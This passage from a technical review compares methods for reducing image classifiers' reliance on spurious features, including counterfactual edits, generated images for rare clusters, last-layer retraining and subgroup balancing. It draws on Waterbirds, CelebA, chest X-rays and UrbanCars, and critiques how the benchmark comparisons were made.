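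For the first four tasks, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the strength of the correlation to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. CFKD has a large lead on the squares and the copyright tag, both of which are artificial. Its lead over DFR on blond hair is 1.6 points, which is too small to rely on without a measure of how much the results vary between runs. The follicle result is the most encouraging, because follicle size varies naturally and CFKD improves on the original classifier by 18 points.

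Unlike CFKD, the competing methods received perfect subgroup labels. But in most of the experiments CFKD had strong help from an "oracle" teacher, a network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues had already conceded in 2023 that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, because anyone with such data should train on it directly. They use it as a repeatable stand-in for a human expert.

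The substitution is reasonable for hair colour, which almost anyone can judge. It's more doubtful for cancer, where a pathologist would have to judge artificial tissue. In an experiment on the squares with a weaker correlation, human feedback also improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's feedback did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the extra images were useless without correct labels.

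CFKD also helped when the training data contained no deliberately added correlation. The researchers attribute this to other, unknown spurious features. Another possible explanation is that the oracle had learned more about the task from its extra data, and some of that knowledge reached the student through the labels. Giving the same oracle to a competing method, for instance to label additional ordinary images, would help distinguish between these explanations.

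Results also depend on the generator. On the cancer task, replacing SCE with other generators gave 55.3, 50.8 and 48.4 percent, no better than the original classifier. The search is also slow, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* presents DiDAE as a source of edits for CFKD that is up to 2,000 times faster. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective method, although Bender also helped develop CFKD.

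### Generating images for rare clusters

SAGE, which Luo and colleagues published in September 2026, needs neither a teacher nor subgroup labels. It generates new images instead of editing existing ones, so there are no pairs of original and edited images to compare.

SAGE first uses CLIP to turn each training image into a list of numbers and groups similar images within each class. The images in a cluster often share a background or other conspicuous feature. When the researchers checked the clusters against the true attributes, 94 percent of images in Waterbirds and 98 percent in CelebA shared their cluster's most common attribute value, but only 72 percent did in MetaShift.

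Luo and colleagues then assign each cluster an invented word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on prompts that combine the class with this word. After merging words with nearly the same meaning, SAGE generates images for each group in inverse proportion to its size. A group with 25 training images would get 19 times as many new ones as a group with 475. The generated images double the size of the training set.

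After ERM training on this mixture, SAGE generates a small second set with the same number of images from each group and uses it to retrain the last layer, as in DFR. The table shows the two uses separately.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on original images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Plus ordinary Stable Diffusion images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
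| Plus images for rare clusters | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Originals only, last layer retrained on generated images (best of three set sizes) | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Full method | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Extra images help only if they target the rare clusters, and even then the gains are 4 to 6 points. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining it on 468 generated images helped far more than adding 4,795 to the training set. This fits earlier evidence that models trained with ERM often learn the core feature but give it too little weight.

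The full method beat the best competitor without subgroup labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. But a developer without subgroup labels has no obvious way to choose the best size for the balanced set, and the size affects the result. Retraining the last layer for Waterbirds with 312, 468 and 624 generated images gave 84.1, 88.6 and 85.9 percent. A rare cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a spurious feature. Each new image takes its class from the prompt, so its label is wrong if the generator draws the wrong bird.

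### Edited patients and newly sampled ones

In the same month, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) directly compared edits with newly generated images in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. Their classifiers detected pleural effusion in chest X-rays from CheXpert. To make sex a spurious feature, they selected training data in which a share $b$ of the men were healthy and the same share of the women were ill. They trained a generator on these biased data and added one generated image for every real one, with the proportions reversed. For example, if 950 of 1,000 real images were of healthy men and 50 were of ill men, 950 of the 1,000 generated images of men would be of ill men, for a total of 1,000 healthy and 1,000 ill.

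An edit adds the disease to a real patient's X-ray or removes it. For a newly sampled image, the generator draws the hidden factors at random, so the patient matches no one in the data. The table shows the AUC on the original, unbiased test set when the images come from a generator with a causal graph.

| Bias level $b$ | All labels: no added images | All labels: edits | All labels: new samples | 1% of labels: no added images | 1% of labels: edits | 1% of labels: new samples |
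|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no bias) | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| 0.8 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| 0.9 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 0.95 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 76.2 |

With all labels available, edits did slightly better than new samples at every bias level above 0.5. At a bias of 0.95, however, edits recovered only 2.5 of the 9.6 points lost to the bias, even though sex and disease were balanced in the enlarged training set. Balancing sex and disease is evidently not enough if the generated patients differ from real ones.

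With 1 percent of the labels, new samples did better than edits throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. An edit keeps realistic detail from its source image, but a few labelled patients allow only a few different edits. Much of the gain in this setting probably has little to do with spurious features, since it was largest when there was no bias to remove.

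The edits can also introduce a new correlation, like SPIRE's grey boxes. The researchers tried a generator that changes other attributes according to what usually accompanies the disease. Older patients more often have pleural effusion, so removing the disease also tended to make the patient look younger. The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert, with and without edited images, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without edited images, 7.7 with this generator, 6.7 with the causal generator, and 6.2 with one that changed only the disease.

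When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman was ill, the AUC was 50.3 percent, essentially chance, and it stayed close to that with either kind of generated image. CFKD, however, still worked on the squares and the copyright tag when the correlation was perfect. This may be because its oracle had learned the task from data in which the two features varied separately, whereas a generator trained only on healthy men and ill women has no examples from which to learn which parts of an X-ray reflect the disease and which reflect the patient's sex.

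## How the gains compare with simpler methods, and where they fail

Whether edited images are worth making depends on what simpler methods achieve with the same data. Published results are hard to compare. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers rarely test their methods against similar ones, and the methods assume different data and different knowledge of the spurious feature. But most papers report results on Waterbirds, and the table shows worst-group accuracy from four of them, along with the subgroup labels each method normally uses.

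| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Subgroup labels used | Goel and colleagues, 2020 | Yadav and colleagues, 2026 | Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Alavi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 72.7 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | – | – | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| Group DRO | training, usually validation too | 83.8 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| DFR | validation | – | 92.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
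| CAMEL (edited pairs) | training and validation | 89.1 | – | – | – |
| Cross-variant method (edited pairs) | training and validation | – | 92.5 | – | – |
| SAGE (newly generated images) | none | – | – | 89.5 | – |
| Consistency term, generated edits | none | – | – | – | 80.0 |
| Consistency term, exact edits | none | – | – | – | 94.0 |

CAMEL beat Group DRO by 5.3 points in 2020, but Group DRO's accuracy varies by 7.8 points across the four papers, so much of CAMEL's lead could come from a weak baseline. Goel and colleagues trained without random flips and crops, which may have lowered the accuracy of both methods. None of the three 2026 papers reran CAMEL, so it isn't clear how it would compare with a well-tuned Group DRO.

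The 2026 columns are also not fully independent, because some of the baselines are probably copied from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues list the same DFR figures for Waterbirds and CelebA, 92.9 and 88.3 percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022. Their DFR result for MetaShift is identical to the one in Yadav and colleagues, including the standard deviation. Alavi trained every method with the same optimiser and kept the network from the last epoch, which makes that column the most even comparison.

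When subgroup labels are available, training on edited pairs has no measurable advantage over DFR. The cross-variant method scores 0.2 points higher, or about one bird in a subgroup of 642. Even without variation between training runs, an accuracy of 92 percent measured on 642 birds would have a sampling error of about 1.1 points, although part of this error cancels when both methods are tested on the same birds. DFR also takes far less compute, since it retrains only one layer.

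Training with exact edits beat DFR by 1.8 points in Alavi's comparison. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.4 and 0.2 points, so the difference is probably real. However, exact edits are possible on Waterbirds only because its pictures are composites. With generated edits, which most developers would have to use, the same training scored 12 points below DFR.

Training with generated edits did worse still on CelebA, reaching 42.8 percent, compared with 44.8 for ERM and 89.9 for DFR. In two of three runs, the automatic checks rejected every proposed edit. In the third, they rejected the direct edit of sex and kept an edit of beards and an irrelevant edit. Results were better on Spawrious, a dataset with spurious backgrounds. Training with generated edits scored 46.5 percent on its harder version, ahead of DFR at 44.1 and ERM at 34.1, and 73.2 percent on an easier version, behind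 Group DRO at 80.1.

### Data balancing and the choice of subgroups

Balancing the training data is simpler than Group DRO and often about as good. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues came within about three points of their best Group DRO result just by discarding images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared Group DRO with resampling, which draws equally from every subgroup for each training batch. The two methods gave similar results on three image datasets and one text dataset, and the choice of subgroups mattered much more than the choice of method.

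Their chest X-ray task shows how the choice can go wrong. The class is pleural effusion, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and sex is a second attribute. Pacemaker presence matches the diagnosis for 95 percent of patients of one sex and 80 percent of the other. A network that relies on pacemakers is therefore more accurate for one sex, and the accuracy gap was 11.6 points on validation images with the same bias. Resampling to balance the data by sex changes nothing, because the two sexes were already equally common and equally likely to be ill. Pacemaker presence still matches the diagnosis in 87.5 percent of the images.

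All four datasets had this structure. The table shows results averaged over the datasets and the two methods. "Second attribute" means sex in the X-rays and, for example, smiling in CelebA.

| Subgroups defined by | Accuracy for the worse value of the second attribute (%) | Gap between its two values (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No subgroups (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Random assignment | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 |
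| Second attribute and class | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Spurious attribute and class | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Balancing the pacemakers was thus the best way to close the gap between men and women. Adding sex to the subgroups helped a little more, perhaps because 80 percent of the images that break the correlation come from one sex, and balancing only pacemakers and diagnoses gives these images more weight.

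For resampling and Group DRO, the badly chosen subgroups differed from ERM by about one point, which is within the standard deviation of roughly two points, so the table shows no clear gain or harm from using them. The harm was clearer for a method that trains the network to represent different subgroups alike, where using the second attribute lowered AUC by up to 14 points on handwritten digits. Label errors mattered less than the choice of subgroups. Group DRO and resampling lost little when up to 10 percent of the labels for the right subgroups were wrong.

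Edited pairs probably have the same weakness, since an edit of a patient's apparent sex would leave the pacemaker in place.

### Nine small datasets

Waterbirds has 56 training images in its smallest subgroup, and many medical datasets have fewer. Delzer and Bender therefore compared methods on very small datasets with very strong correlations. They used the five tasks from Bender and colleagues' 2025 tests of counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) and made two versions of each except the follicle task, for a total of nine datasets. Each dataset has 800 training images and 200 validation images, except the follicle dataset.

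In the symmetric versions, the attribute agrees with the label in 98 percent of images in each class. In the asymmetric versions, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly. Each minority subgroup has eight training images and two validation images. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights, so they could not have learned the core features from pretraining.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. This is weaker support than a reproducibility study would normally give, because both authors also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper. CFKD's scores on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical to the decimal in the two papers. The new evidence therefore comes from the asymmetric versions:

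| Average group accuracy (%), asymmetric versions | Original classifier | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

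P-ClArC removes from the network's internal features the direction that RR-ClArC penalises.

CFKD's lead on blond hair is large, but the comparison favours it because its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR was also at a disadvantage. It normally uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same data, so they gave it eight training images from each subgroup, 32 in total. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was near zero and retraining changed little. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per subgroup, some of which the network still got wrong, and it raised average group accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 percent, close to CFKD's 83.9.

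### The failure on Camelyon17

On the asymmetric Camelyon17 dataset, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4 percent but lowered accuracy on the worst subgroup from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Group DRO raised worst-subgroup accuracy to 75.6 percent.

Delzer and Bender could not determine the cause. They suspected the edited images, since the retraining that follows is simple and unlikely to fail. The edits looked plausible to them. Some seemed to change the cells, which would be a real change of class, and others mainly changed the colour that distinguishes the two hospitals. But they are not pathologists, and no reference image exists of a correct edit for a given tissue sample, so they could not tell whether the edited tissue was realistic or whether the teacher had labelled it correctly. Without knowing the cause, they had no clear way to choose better settings, and the edits took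 too much computation for an exhaustive search.

CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer of the same network, and DFR gained 6.4 points, so the network's features were good enough to support a better classifier. The fault therefore probably lies in the edited images, the teacher's labels or the stopping rule. CFKD gained 23 points on the symmetric Camelyon17 dataset, so the generator can evidently produce useful edits of this kind of tissue. The failure is worrying because a developer who can't judge edited tissue would have no warning of it.

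### Choosing a model with two validation images

Developers usually train several versions of a classifier and keep the one that does best on validation images. This works badly when a subgroup has only two of them. Accuracy on that subgroup can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and a single image moves the average over four subgroups by 12.5 points. For a classifier whose true accuracy on the subgroup is 80 percent, the standard error is

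$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2}} \approx 0.28$$

or 28 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 64 images.

Trying more settings makes the problem worse. A poor classifier that is right on 30 percent of the subgroup has a 9 percent chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85 percent. A good classifier with 80 percent accuracy has only a 64 percent chance, so the search may well discard it in favour of a poor one that got both right by luck.

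When Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond-hair data, they got the highest validation accuracy by applying it at the first layer but the highest test accuracy by applying it at the sixth. This mismatch was worse for RR-ClArC, which has more settings to tune. Group DRO had only one setting to tune and gave steadier results.

Missing subgroup labels make the problem harder. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the regions that most influenced the network's decision. SpRAy worked well when the spurious feature was background brightness, but gave no usable labels for sex in CelebA, where the clusters often reflected background colour. On the symmetric smiling data, only 20 percent of the images it assigned to one minority subgroup belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from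 68.7 to 57.0 percent. One of its 20 best candidates on the validation set would have done about as well as the version with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to a worse choice.

CFKD uses feedback accuracy for selection, so it needs no subgroup labels, while Alavi skips selection and always keeps the last epoch. Neither approach measures how well the finished classifier does on rare subgroups. Developers need more real images of those subgroups to measure that.

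### Several spurious features at once

Waterbirds and most of the datasets above have one known spurious feature, but ordinary photographs can have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study two at once. Each picture shows a car on an urban or rural background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95 percent of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25 percent of the images.

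The table compares methods that had labels for only one of the two features. The accuracies are calculated from the drops that Li and colleagues report. "Subsampling" means discarding images until the labelled subgroups are equal in size.

| Accuracy on UrbanCars (%) | Usual mix | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
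| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Reducing reliance on one feature increased reliance on the other every time. The worst case was subsampling by object, which cut accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3 to 32.9 percent. These changes are much too large to be due to chance, even though the test set has only 500 images.

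Subsampling with both labels avoids the trade-off but leaves little training data. According to the appendix of *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, each class has 4,000 training images, so the rarest subgroup in each class has about 10. Cutting all eight subgroups to that size leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images.

Edits can cause the same problem if they cover only one feature. Chang and colleagues' method, which trains on factual and counterfactual images, removed the drop in accuracy for unusual objects in tests by Li and colleagues, but slightly increased the drop for unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, edits both features and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. It reached 90.8 percent accuracy when both features were unusual. It doesn't need subgroup labels for training, but the developer has to know both features in advance.

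Alavi later explained the trade-off for a linear classifier. Let each feature have a strength $s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, where $u$ is how often it indicates the right class in training. Edits that randomise a feature remove it from the decision. If the core feature is intact, the classifier is right when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{usual}} s_j - \sum_{\text{unusual}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums run over the spurious features that the edits do not cover.

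Suppose the core feature predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time, giving it a strength of 2.2, and the background and object each do so 95 percent of the time, giving each a strength of 2.9. A car on an unusual background beside a usual object scores $2.2 - 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2$, so the classifier gets it right, but only because the object cancels the effect of the background. Training on edited objects removes the object's contribution, so the score falls to $2.2 - 2.9 = -0.7$ and the classifier gets the car wrong.

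If both the object and the background are unusual, however, the score rises from $-3.6$ to $-0.7$ when the edits cover the object and to 2.2 when they also cover the background. In this model, covering another feature can therefore lower a particular subgroup's accuracy but never worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, accuracy with both features unusual also rose in every row, although the two-point rise for subsampling by object could be chance.

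The same pattern appeared in deep networks. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, editing only the background lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Editing both features raised it to 98.2 percent. The losses were larger in a test with eight spurious features added to photographs of cats and dogs. When the edits covered four of these features, accuracy on images where only the other four were unusual fell by an average of 42.4 points.

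A test based on the flip rate can also miss spurious features when they are redundant. With eight spurious features, changing one rarely changes the predicted class, because the others still outweigh it. The flip-based test found no spurious features in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the logits found all eight in every run.

On UrbanCars, training with exact edits of both features gave 94.1 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.9 for DFR, 80.5 for Group DRO and 20.0 for ERM. Generated edits reached 72.0 percent, with runs between 64.8 and 76.8. Exact edits beat DFR by seven points here but by less than two on Waterbirds, so their advantage may be greater when the rarest subgroup has very few images. But this result depends on having an edit for every important feature. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, showing that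 a classifier avoids the known spurious features does not show that it uses the right ones.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on more images does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, partly because the model classified other objects as cartons. CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, lost only about 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points with the watermark. LAION, a public collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons.

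Some large models relied less on one spurious feature and more on another. A model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 10.4 points when Li and colleagues changed the background, compared with 5.4 for an ImageNet model of the same design. Small shifts in the carton results deserve less weight, because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points.

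Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied why the internal features of pretrained encoders reveal things people can't see about how a photograph was taken and processed, including the make of camera and the strength of JPEG compression. They traced this to correlations in the training data. In LAION, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

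To test the explanation, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how often its images used that setting. When the setting was unrelated to the class, the trained network's features contained almost no information about compression. As the correlation grew stronger, the features contained more of this information, and accuracy on ordinary test images eventually fell. The features also became more informative about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not changed.

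The researchers measured the effect on recognition by classifying each photograph according to its nearest neighbours in the encoder's features. In one condition, only the images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the photograph. In the other, only the images of other classes did. A difference in accuracy between the conditions means that compression interferes with recognising the object. This interference grew as the planted correlation became stronger. Networks trained on captioned photographs behaved similarly when the researchers strengthened the natural link between subject and camera settings.

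When Stojnić and colleagues trained a small added layer to hide JPEG settings, the features of several pretrained encoders also became less sensitive to other traces, the opposite of what happened with UrbanCars. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and camera type all leave fine pixel patterns, which a network may detect in the same way, whereas a background and a fire hydrant have little in common. Training with simple alterations (random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey) also greatly reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera traces.

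Invisible traces are a particular problem for edited images because the generator adds its own. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to fine pixel patterns partly explains why some encoders recognise generated images well. These encoders may be more likely to ignore the background only when a picture has been edited.

Pretraining makes reliance on a known feature easier to correct. On Waterbirds with a watermark, Alavi retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using exact edits, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7 percent, close to the 98.2 percent from retraining the whole network. Retraining only the last layer failed for a network trained from random weights on cats and dogs with four spurious features. It reached 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for full retraining, because the original network had hardly learned to recognise the animals.
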